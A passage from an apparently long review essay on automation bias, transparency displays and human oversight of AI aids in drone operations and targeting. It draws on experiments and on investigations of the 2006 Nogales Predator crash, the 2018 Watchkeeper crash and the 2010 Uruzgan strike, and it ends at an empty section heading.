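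In *Split-Second Decisions*, people with AI help were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but the shorter time limit did not increase this effect. Time pressure alone did not significantly change moral choices either. This is surprising because two earlier studies that Salatino and colleagues cite found that time pressure hurt performance in tasks with right answers. In one, people screening luggage did worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9, whether or not they had an aid. In the other, people assigning uncrewed vehicles caught fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

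Repetition may explain part of the difference. The experiment had four blocks of 15 dilemmas, but the researchers had selected only 15 in total, so participants presumably saw each one four times. Someone who remembers a scenario can answer in four seconds without much thought. A sample of this size could also miss a modest effect. An operator with four seconds to judge a new situation may therefore have more difficulty than the result suggests.

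The effects on felt responsibility were statistically significant but small:

| Condition | Average responsibility rating (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |

AI help lowered participants' responsibility ratings by six points on a 200-point scale, but they still felt largely responsible. Vanity or a sense of duty may have inflated all the ratings, but that would not explain why the same people gave lower ratings with AI. However, they rated their responsibility repeatedly, both with and without AI, so they might have guessed what the researchers expected. *Split-Second Decisions* adds that participants seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake. An obvious error may remind people that the choice is theirs. If so, the responsibility ratings would be most misleading for a system that is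 nearly always right.

### When delegation makes people behave worse

A slightly lower rating does not necessarily change what people do. Experiments on cheating and money, where participants' choices had consequences outside the simulation, provide better evidence that sharing a decision with a machine can weaken restraint. In 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that people cheated more when they could delegate the act to AI, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat*.

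PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that about half of participants stayed honest when they instructed the machine with examples (supervised learning), but only 12 to 16 percent did when they set it a goal. Setting a goal lets a person profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports that people who involved an AI in dividing money gave less to the other person, and that those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it.

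These results support a version of the moral buffer in which the controls matter as much as the display. An operator who tells a swarm to "prioritise speed" may accept risks to bystanders that they would refuse to approve one by one. But the participants cheated for their own profit, and a drone operator gains no money from a strike, so the effect may not be the same size in drone operators.

### Distance and what the operator sees

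The moral buffer argument of Cummings assumes that distance weakens restraint, for which the classic evidence is Stanley Milgram's work at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram compared four arrangements, with 40 participants in each:

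| Position of the victim | Participants who went to the highest voltage |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only when he pounded on the wall | 65% |
| In another room, with his voice audible | 62.5% |
| In the same room | 40% |
| In the same room, with the participant forcing his hand onto a shock plate | 30% |

The overall trend is clear, but the individual steps are harder to interpret. With 40 people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop between hearing the man and sharing a room with him runs from about 1 to 44 percentage points. That step also changed several things at once, because the participant came physically closer, saw the man suffer, and knew that the man could see who was hurting him. A high-resolution camera lets a remote operator see the victim but doesn't reproduce the other two changes.

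Milgram also varied the distance between the participant and the experimenter. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end. Drone crews are far from the people they watch, but their superiors can reach them by radio and chat throughout a mission, and can often see the same video.

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) tried to isolate the effect of remoteness on killing. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, they gave 317 students ten ladybugs each and told them to kill at least two with a grinding machine, which was a convincing fake. Students who sat two feet from the machine killed fewer than those who saw and heard it over a video link. Among the remote students, believing the machine was across the country rather than in the same building made no significant difference.

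This suggests physical distance matters little once a person is acting through a screen. The experiment also avoids a weakness of most simulations, because the students believed the insects would really die. But every remote student had the same kind of video link, so the experiment cannot show whether a sharper or closer picture would have made them more restrained. Killing a ladybug is also a poor proxy for killing a person whom an operator has watched for days.

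What people know or believe about a victim can change their behaviour even when distance stays the same. In a similar bug-killing task, Webber (2014) found that participants killed more readily and felt less guilt when the insects were made to seem less human. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) examined a situation closer to reading labels on an operator's screen. In the study, 464 Americans were asked whether a pilot should bomb a farmhouse to kill a maker of chemical weapons for Islamic State if the bomb would also kill a second person inside. The proportion who said yes was 77.9 percent when the second person was an enemy soldier, 58.5 percent when nothing was known about him, and 24.2 percent when he was an innocent civilian.

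If respondents were weighing the odds that the stranger was a soldier or a civilian, their answers would fit a 64 percent chance that he was a soldier. Some added suspicion isn't absurd, since someone in a farmhouse with a weapons maker may well be an accomplice. But respondents also thought the stranger deserved death more than a farmer known to profit from the war did, which suggests that they assumed guilt when they lacked information. The pattern was similar in a repeat with 271 Americans in 2020. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the opposite presumption, that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

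Participants gave opinions about a written story and did not have to act on them. Even so, marking a figure "unknown", or not labelling it at all, may bias an operator's judgement. A designer could show operators the same picture from the same distance and test whether the label "status unknown, presume civilian" makes them more cautious than "unknown".

In a rescue, how close the drone is to the victims may matter more than how close its operator is. In *On having very long arms*, Nagel and Waldmann found that people judged a distant person to have a stronger duty to help when that person's means of helping were close to the victims. By that standard, an operator whose drone is hovering over a survivor has a stronger duty to help than one whose drone is still in its case.

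### People who expect to explain themselves

How responsible operators feel may depend on what their organisation asks of them as well as on the interface. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a follow-up to their 1999 experiment on simulated flying. Students who expected to have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who did not.

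Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the earlier work, helps to explain why. An aid that was right about 94 percent of the time raised students' average score from 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100. But with the aid, students missed on average 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 without it, and followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. In later studies, participants read scenarios that presented the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings side by side, and they showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people with an aid mostly fail to look at other evidence, rather than looking at it and dismissing it.

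People who are held accountable for accuracy have a reason to check the information they are given, but this cannot help an operator whose interface shows the label "armed" and nothing to compare it with. It should also matter what operators are accountable for, because an operator who has to answer for speed has a reason to accept the label without checking it.

Small later studies with students and volunteers suggest the same. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, 52 students identified simulated combat targets with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the researchers held them accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 participants play a resource-sharing game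 with no authority figure in the room and told half of them that they would be interviewed afterwards. That half shared more with their automated partner, but the game did not test whether they caught its errors.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots of modern airliners did not significantly change their performance, but whether the pilots already felt accountable did matter. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), Mosier and colleagues reported that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Still, an experimenter's interview may add little for a pilot who already answers to an airline, a regulator and the passengers.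 Drone crews probably resemble the pilots more than the students in this respect, because their actions leave logs and recordings.

The effect of accountability also depends on the audience and timing. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability improves thinking most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know the audience's views. Drone crews usually know that a review is possible, but they may also know what their commander hopes to hear. The easiest decision to defend is then the one the commander wants, whatever the sensors show. Careful justification also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which describes a very similar experiment with 40 people, the accountable participants were slower. An operator with four seconds to decide may know that an inquiry will follow and still have no chance to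 check anything.

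## Experiments on display design and on supervising several vehicles

Operators need information on the screen to check a machine's advice. Designers try to provide it with transparency displays, which show the automation's planned action, the reasons for it, and its confidence level. Psychologists have tested many of these displays on people who choose plans for uncrewed vehicles. These operators may have less than half a minute per decision, so a display has to improve their choices without taking too long to read.

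### The plan, the reasons and the forecast

Many of these displays follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It adapts Endsley's three levels of situational awareness to the automation itself:

- **Level 1:** the automation's current state, goal and plan, such as "send drone 2 to search the harbour".
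- **Level 2:** its reasons and the constraints it considered, such as "drone 2 is faster and drone 1 is low on fuel".
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is, such as "arrival in six minutes, but fog may slow the drone".

Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on each other, the SAT levels are independent, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). A designer can therefore leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the plan and the forecast. Nobody had tested that idea when Bhaskara reviewed the early experiments for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017).

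The model covers the automation's reasoning, which may be wrong. An explanation can accurately show a bad calculation, and the operator then has to find the mistake.

### Defending a base with a fallible planner

The best-known result in favour of transparency displays comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants defended a base with air, sea and ground vehicles. For each mission, a software planner recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Participants did eight missions with each of three displays. In three of each eight, outside information such as the commander's intent made Plan A the wrong choice.

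Bhaskara reports most of the rates below. The figures for the plan alone follow from the gains she reports. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the numbers of correct and wrong recommendations (five and three).

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
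| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The reasons helped participants whether the advice was good or bad. Notes on uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", helped participants almost entirely by making them reject bad advice. Neither addition slowed participants down or increased their workload.

However, the conditions were favourable. The planner's recommendations could be wrong, but Bhaskara notes that the information explaining them was always accurate. The planner also failed in more than a third of missions, which gave participants good reason to stay alert.

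Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the rest of the forecast. Participants again performed best with the most information, but this time they took longer to respond. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated a similar interface, reports that usability appeared to fall when the screen showed uncertainty, even though performance rose. A buyer who chose a display based on which one operators liked might therefore reject the one that helped them most.

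### More explanation and more agreement

A research group at the University of Western Australia has since run a series of similar experiments, with less encouraging results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. They compared travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, then adjusted for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender gave the right answer 75 percent of the time.

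The basic display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. The fuller display added bar charts of the Recommender's calculations. If the Recommender had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart, so a participant could find the error by comparing the two.

The charts in the fuller display helped participants accept more of the correct recommendations, about 91 percent compared with 86 percent with the basic display. They did not help participants catch wrong recommendations, 73 percent of which were rejected with the fuller display and 72 percent with the basic one. The average time for a correct decision fell from 11.7 seconds with the basic display to 10.7 with the fuller one.

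The published rates imply that participants chose the right vehicle in about 83 percent of missions with the basic display and 87 percent with the fuller one. In earlier practice missions without any aid, they chose correctly 83 percent of the time and took about 14 seconds. Some of the later speed came from experience, but the Recommender with its basic display still seems to have saved time without improving accuracy.

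Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of the group's experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. On average, with fuller displays, participants made correct decisions faster, had a lower workload, trusted the automation more and told good advice from bad more accurately. Their accuracy improved because they accepted more correct recommendations. They did not get better at rejecting wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender. The group's two newest experiments, with 73 and 88 students, did not clearly reproduce the gain in accuracy. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues that the 2024 paper cites, a fuller display made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

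Mercado's participants may have caught more errors because their planner failed more often. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment that varied the Recommender's reliability and the detail of its explanations. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, more detail helped participants reject wrong advice from a less reliable Recommender but did not stop them from relying too much on a more reliable one. This is a problem for targeting software, since an army will want a system that is rarely wrong. The explanations also differed, as Mercado's participants read accurate reasons while the Australian students saw a tidy chart that could contain the error.

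*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, tested removing the recommendation and leaving operators to judge the evidence themselves. Extra information improved participants' decisions only when they also had a recommendation, although they seemed to examine the information more closely without one.

Letting operators decide when to see the details did not help either. In the 2025 experiments, participants who had the choice opened the fuller display in only 41 percent of missions, although doing so caused no delay. In the second experiment, 21 of 88 never opened it and 12 always did. Participants opened it more often when a mission looked difficult, but in the first experiment, a larger bonus penalty for mistakes did not make them open it more often. The risk of losing a few dollars is a weak substitute for the risk of killing someone, but designers should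 still not assume that operators will open the fuller display whenever the stakes are high.

### A timestamp that made things worse

Small differences in wording and layout can matter as much as the amount of information. In experiments by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy using RoboLeader, a program that recommended route changes. One version gave only the recommendation. Another added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also showed how old that information was, such as one hour.

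When participants knew little about the alternative route, showing them the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices without adding to their workload. Adding the age of the report cancelled this benefit, and performance fell back to about the level seen without any explanation. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes the time as ambiguous and hard to interpret. Participants also reported more trust in the two versions they did worse with, so higher trust does not prove that a display is better.

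This complicates the case for putting a timestamp on a red icon. Operators need to know that a report is old, but they cannot tell from "1 hour" whether the fog has probably cleared. A label such as "old report, check again" might work better, though it would need its own test.

In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the explanations did not help overall. The explanations seemed to harm people who had described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

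Evidence from professionals is scarce. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 studies of agent transparency and found a generally positive trend in its effects, with higher workload in only two studies. But 12 of the studies used participants without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

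One of the exceptions tested licensed nuclear plant operators. When the screen showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled, operators responded faster to faults and found the task less complex. When a program ran the whole plant and reported its activities on separate displays, operators gained no clear benefit, noticed fewer deviations and checked less. The type of automation changed along with the layout, so the comparison does not prove that separate displays caused the problem, but it does give designers a reason to put explanations beside what they explain. Puscas raises a related concern that dashboards explaining AI can make an interface so complex that they weaken human control.

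### Showing how sure the software is

An explanation gives the reasons for the software's answer, while a confidence score shows how likely that answer is to be right. Helldin and colleagues (2014) tested something close to the problem of the red icon by having participants classify targets with an automated classifier. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, showing the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors increased correct classifications and trust, but also increased the time taken and the workload. That trade-off may be worthwhile when an operator can keep watching a suspect, but not when the operator has ten seconds to stop a missile.

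McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots advice about ice on their aircraft, along with a graph of the system's current confidence. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. But the graph also encouraged many of them to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues also tested the effect of showing the Recommender's confidence. About half of the participants saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these words meant 90 and 60 percent. Exactly 90 percent of the "highly" confident recommendations and 60 percent of the "somewhat" confident ones were right, but showing the labels did not improve accuracy, speed or workload overall.

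Participants did not ignore the labels:

| Recommender's confidence | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat (60% right) | 87% | 74% | 82% |
| Highly (90% right) | 91% | 64% | 88% |

High confidence made participants accept more advice, whether good or bad, so they did better when the advice was good and worse when it was bad. They did not become better at telling good advice from bad.

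The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows why this is hard to fix. Participants who accepted every "highly confident" recommendation without checking it would have been right 90 percent of the time, slightly more often than those who checked. If all errors were equally bad, checking would not have been worth the effort. In a strike, however, the same strategy would mean approving every wrong recommendation labelled "highly confident". A good confidence score therefore indicates where checking is most likely to find an error, but not how serious that error would be.

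The format of the score may matter less than designers hope. Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with an aid that showed its certainty as a rating, odds such as 39 to 1, or a percentage. None of the formats improved decisions. Alarms with several grades, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", have worked better than alarms with two, perhaps because they help people judge when an alert deserves attention.

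### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Every second an operator spends reading a display is a second away from the other vehicles. A simple formula estimates how many vehicles one person can manage:

**vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to prepare it for another such period. If these are 60 and 15 seconds, the operator can attend to four other vehicles for 15 seconds each while the first works alone, and so can supervise five in total. If a careful check adds 45 seconds to each visit, the interaction time rises to 60 seconds and the operator can supervise only two.

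One operator can therefore supervise at most five vehicles, since five visits of 15 seconds fill the whole 75-second cycle. If the operator spends an extra 45 seconds checking one vehicle carefully, each of the other four has to wait 45 seconds longer than it can safely work alone. This gives the operator a strong reason not to check carefully, whatever the display offers.

The formula omits several things that push the number down:

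- **Switching:** operators need time to recall what a vehicle was doing. Five seconds per visit would reduce the answer from five to four.
- **Timing:** vehicles don't need attention in an orderly sequence. Two may find a possible target at the same moment.
- **Differences between vehicles:** a drone crossing open sea can wait longer than one circling a crowd.
- **Other work:** the operator also has to answer commanders, read messages and rest.
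- **Quality:** a hasty decision and a sound one count the same if they take equally long.

Deciding what counts as "acceptably" is also a value judgement. The neglect time may be an hour if "acceptably" means that a drone stays on course, but a few seconds if it means that nobody walks into the target area unnoticed. Better autopilots lengthen the first period but not necessarily the second. If eight drones each find one doubtful target every ten minutes, and each target takes a minute to check carefully, the operator must spend eight minutes of every ten checking, however well the drones fly themselves.

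In the 2024 Australian experiment, the faster display saved one second per decision, which may not be enough to let an operator supervise another vehicle. If the average decision times were interaction times, and each vehicle could work alone for 60 seconds, the formula would give six vehicles with either display.

Experience with supervising several vehicles has also been discouraging. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed systems about the Pentagon's plan to have one supervisor manage several vehicles and do the work of two or three people. They concluded that interfaces barely supported control of a single vehicle, and noted that an attempt to have one operator control several Predators, the Reaper's predecessor, had met with limited success. They also warned against adding automation to monitor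 the automation, because the supervisor would then have to monitor that too.

### Autonomy that responds to the operator's body

Some researchers want the number of tasks to change with the operator's condition. In adaptive autonomy, sensors measure brain activity, heart rhythm, breathing or eye movements, and software estimates whether the operator is overloaded or tired. The software then moves tasks from the person to the machine or back. Longo's study belongs to STEADFAST, a Dutch project exploring adaptive autonomy for drone swarms. He cites research in aviation and human-robot interaction suggesting that such systems can even out workload and prevent overload, and he considers the approach promising for performance.

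Automation that lowers operators' workload can also reduce their awareness. In earlier work with RoboLeader, participants showed automation bias when the program had a high level of autonomy. Longo also links passive monitoring to a weaker sense of control and less readiness to step in.

The system also becomes less predictable, because the operator may not know why the autonomy level has changed or which measurement, such as a heartbeat or glance, triggered the change. If overload is rare, unnecessary changes could also be frequent, because even fairly accurate software would raise mostly false alarms, as with a single sensor that flags armed people.

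The hardest moral decisions may produce the same physical signs as overload. If an operator's heart races because a child has walked into view, software that responds by taking over would remove human judgement when it is most needed. Longo warns of "moral deskilling", in which operators lose practical judgement because the machine keeps them away from difficult cases, while they remain responsible for the outcome.

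Monitoring operators also threatens their privacy. An employer could later use data collected to detect fatigue in decisions about promotion or discipline, and an operator in a military hierarchy may not feel free to refuse. Software trained on typical operators may wrongly classify neurodivergent operators, whose attention or senses work differently from the norm, as unfit or in need of closer supervision. Longo recommends letting operators see why autonomy changes and override the change, and setting clear limits on how others may use the data. These safeguards require some attention from operators, who have little to spare when overloaded.

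### Cockpits for directing drones

Pilots directing drones from inside a fighter face the greatest demands on their attention. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a prototype from the German Aerospace Center. Software plans the mission and the drones carry it out with a high level of autonomy, while the pilot monitors progress, sets priorities and chooses between alternative plans.

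The screen has a map, a summary of each plan and a panel for details. The summary shows bars for overall mission success, compliance with the objectives, and risk. Below them are icons for factors including timing, use of resources and danger to the drones. Icons are grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. The pilot can click on an icon to see more. In one example, an air defence missile system appears near an airfield that eight drones are about to attack. The current plan turns red, and the software offers two alternatives beside it.

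This layout is meant to prevent information overload by showing a summary first and details on request. Earlier simulator studies with airline and drone pilots support using coloured icons to spot abnormal states. But the Australian students often did not open the details, and a fighter pilot will have less time to do so.

The summary figures could also be misread. In one example, a plan has 60 percent compliance, 80 percent risk and an "expected overall mission success rate" of 40 percent. Ernst and colleagues describe the overall figure as the sum of the two measures below it, but it matches the average of 60 percent compliance and 20 percent safety. By that rule, leaving every drone on the ground, with no compliance and no risk, would score 50 percent, which is higher than the plan's score. The numbers are only illustrative, but a pilot would need to know whether 40 percent is a probability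 of success or an average of two scores.

Ernst and colleagues write that the human is crucial when a plan needs ethical review. The risks they list for the permanent summary concern the pilot's aircraft, the drones, friendly forces and mishaps, but none specifically covers civilians on the ground. A pilot comparing two plans could see from the summary which one endangers more drones, but have to look elsewhere to compare the danger to civilians.

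*Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes a workshop in which German Air Force pilots reviewed the mock-up. They liked the layout but thought it gave too much detail about risk. They wanted more information on the map, and they wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible. They preferred to adjust plans through broad settings, for example by changing the accepted level of risk or giving task allocation priority over timing. Such settings save time, but they resemble the goal-setting controls with which people cheated most in experiments on delegation. The workshop collected opinions and did not measure how well pilots chose between plans.

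### Speed, awareness, accuracy and ethical quality

A display that improves one kind of performance may do nothing for another:

| Feature | Speed | Awareness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and forecasts | Faster in the pooled Australian experiments, unchanged for Mercado and colleagues, slower for Stowers and colleagues | Mixed across the nine studies in the 2022 review that measured it | Good advice accepted more often, with mixed results for rejecting bad advice |
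| Sensor uncertainty | Slower for Helldin and colleagues | Not reported | More targets classified correctly |
| Confidence in each recommendation | No overall change in the 2024 experiment | Not measured | No overall change in the 2024 experiment |
| Details on request | No clear gain over a fixed display | Not measured | No gain |

Even the column on awareness combines different measures. Some researchers pause the task and ask participants what is happening, while others ask participants to rate their own awareness. One study in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues used both methods and found an improvement only when participants were asked what was happening. People's ratings may reflect their confidence more than their knowledge.

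Selkowitz and colleagues used the first method with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included forecasts. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Their task was to monitor the robot, so the result does not show whether better awareness would have improved a decision.

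These experiments did not measure ethical quality, so the table has no column for it. The right answer was the vehicle with the best score, the better route or the correct type of target. Participants did not have to decide how much harm to civilians was acceptable, or give reasons that others could examine. The Israeli experiment on explanations came closer to such decisions, but it measured only approval.

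Accuracy can be a poor guide to ethical quality even when the right answer is known. In the 2024 Australian experiment, the fuller display reduced mistakes from about 17.5 to 13.5 per 100 missions. Wrongly rejected recommendations fell from 10.5 to about 6.8, while wrongly accepted ones hardly changed, from 7 to about 6.8. If each wrong rejection led to another look and each wrong acceptance killed a civilian, operators with the fuller display would be more accurate but kill almost as many civilians.

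## What investigations of accidents and mistaken strikes found

Investigators of crashes and mistaken strikes already know the outcome and can rarely test whether a different screen would have changed it. Their purpose also shapes what they look for. A transport safety board investigates to prevent future crashes, while a general investigating a strike may also have to recommend reprimands.

### A fuel lever that doubled as a camera control

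On 25 April 2006 a Predator B drone patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes how the control station contributed to the crash.

The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from one and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the other, but either console could fly the aircraft. On the console flying the aircraft, pushing the "condition lever" forward let fuel reach the engine, and the middle position cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and was usually in the middle position.

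When the pilot's console froze, he moved to the camera console and transferred control to it. He had not first pushed the lever forward, so the transfer cut off the fuel. He saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The head-up display at the camera console did not show engine readings, because camera operators do not need them. A lower screen listed engine warnings among several others, in no order of priority. An alarm sounded, but every fault had the same tone, and a technician in the station who heard it thought a satellite link had dropped, according to the Board's factual report as reprinted in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*.

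The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen too. He shut down the ground transmitter so that the drone would climb and fly its stored route for a lost link, but without an engine it could only glide. To save its battery, the drone also switched off its satellite link and the transponder that air traffic controllers used to track it. Recorded data later showed that the console had been working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the fault quickly.

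The Board found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the station. It listed repeated console freezes, poor maintenance and the agency's weak oversight as contributing factors. The pilot said he had been in a hurry. *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007) adds that the pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose consoles had no such lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, twice before take-off on that flight.

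Following the checklist would have prevented the crash, but so would a better design. After the accident, designers proposed blocking any transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This would protect even a hurried pilot who didn't know what was wrong. There had also been a warning in 2004, when a Coast Guard crew flying a very similar aircraft cut off its fuel while switching positions but managed to restart the engine.

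The Board has no power to punish, and it addressed 17 of its 22 recommendations to the border agency. But a month after the crash, an Air Force representative rejected the pilot's request to serve as a Predator B pilot because he had not finished his training.

### Six seconds over the grass

The British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone, lands itself. On 13 June 2018, one Watchkeeper, WK050, touched down in a crosswind at West Wales Airport, but its landing system did not sense the ground, so it aborted the landing and began to climb to try again, as designed. The pilots did not notice because they were watching the drone's video, which showed grass after the drone drifted off the runway. Four seconds after the automatic abort, the first pilot ordered an abort manually and got no response. Two seconds later he cut the engine. The drone, then 40 feet up, glided across a road into a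 tree.

Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022), in *Maritime autonomous surface ships*, reconstructed the crew's thinking from the official accident report. They used the Perceptual Cycle Model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. In this model, information from the world activates a schema, a mental template built from experience. The schema directs what a person does, including where they look next, and those actions bring in new information that confirms or changes the schema.

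In their account, the crew began to follow their schema for a landing when air traffic control reported that the drone had touched down. Drones had often drifted off the centreline at that airport, so the drift surprised no one. The video then showed grass that seemed to be still, and the crew concluded that the drone had landed on it. They knew from trials that a Watchkeeper slows faster on grass than on a runway and that they had to cut the engine quickly. Each step was reasonable if the drone was on the ground.

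A second version of the loop describes what should have happened. A pilot who expects a landing checks the display computer for the words "ground contact", finds an abort alert instead, and then sees from the altitude and climb rate that the drone is rising. The two versions differ mainly in which screen the pilots were watching. The camera was meant for reconnaissance. The second pilot had turned it backwards to protect the lens, which may be why he first reported that the drone was drifting left when it was drifting right.

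The official inquiry named the engine cut as the cause and the crew's loss of situational awareness as a causal factor. It also found that the alert was hard to see and that the interface had contributed. Lynch and colleagues suggest enlarging the alert, adding a sound, or switching off the video during landing. These ideas are sensible, but they did not test them in the reconstruction. They worked from the report with four experts and did not interview the crew, so the schemas are inferences. Three of the five authors worked for Thales, which makes the Watchkeeper.

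Five of the Army's 54 aircraft of this type had crashed by the time the findings came out, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*. Janes reports that after two crashes in 2017, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for giving crews "a disproportionate level of complexity".

In this accident, the pilot overrode the automation's correct decision without knowing that it had made one, so the accident is neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion in the usual sense.

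### Children and "possible children" in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, two US Army helicopters attacked three vehicles in southern Afghanistan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. A Predator crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for hours and described them to American special forces on the ground. The commander of those forces believed that insurgents were coming to attack his men. The passengers were job seekers, students, shopkeepers and families travelling together for safety.

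*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, traces the messages minute by minute. At 5:34 a.m. video analysts in Florida reported a "possible weapon" on one man. At 5:36 they reported at least one child, and at 5:38 two children. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot asked angrily why the analysts had not written "possible child". The pilot then told the controller on the ground that there was a "possible rifle" and "two possible children".

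The analysts had expressed doubt about the weapon but not about the children. By the time the message reached the ground, both reports sounded equally doubtful, although no new evidence had arrived. People lost this distinction in conversation, but fusion software can also lose it by passing on a category without its source or confidence.

Another label changed between the ground commander and the helicopter crews. The commander asked for an "AirTIC", an informal request for aircraft in case fighting started, but the crews received it as a "TIC" (troops in contact), which means that soldiers are already exchanging fire. The crews hurried to what they thought was a battle.

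The drone crew also interpreted ambiguous behaviour as hostile. When they saw no weapons, they took it as a sign that the men were hiding them, and when the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the sensor operator took it as typical of the Taliban. An officer on duty at the special forces' operations centre in Kandahar might have questioned this, but he had been in the post for three weeks and had little training, and his seniors were asleep. The centre's log has no entries for two hours after 5:36.

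Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's inquiry, called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) also faults the command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were no threat. Four officers received reprimands and two received milder admonishments.

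Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* explains that an Army inquiry could criticise the Air Force drone crew but could not recommend discipline for it, so McHale asked the Air Force to investigate. The crew's commanding officer objected that the controller on the ground had been eager to strike before the crew was. Gregory finds merit in both the criticism and the objection, because others had already portrayed the convoy as a threat and the crew strengthened that belief.

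The New York Times article *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* reports that military officials later blamed information overload, since the crew had to watch video while handling dozens of chat and radio exchanges. Overload may have made the crew less careful. But the transcript shows that they read the messages about children within a minute or two, discussed them and disputed them, so they did not need a tidier chat window to notice them.

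### A white Toyota in Kabul

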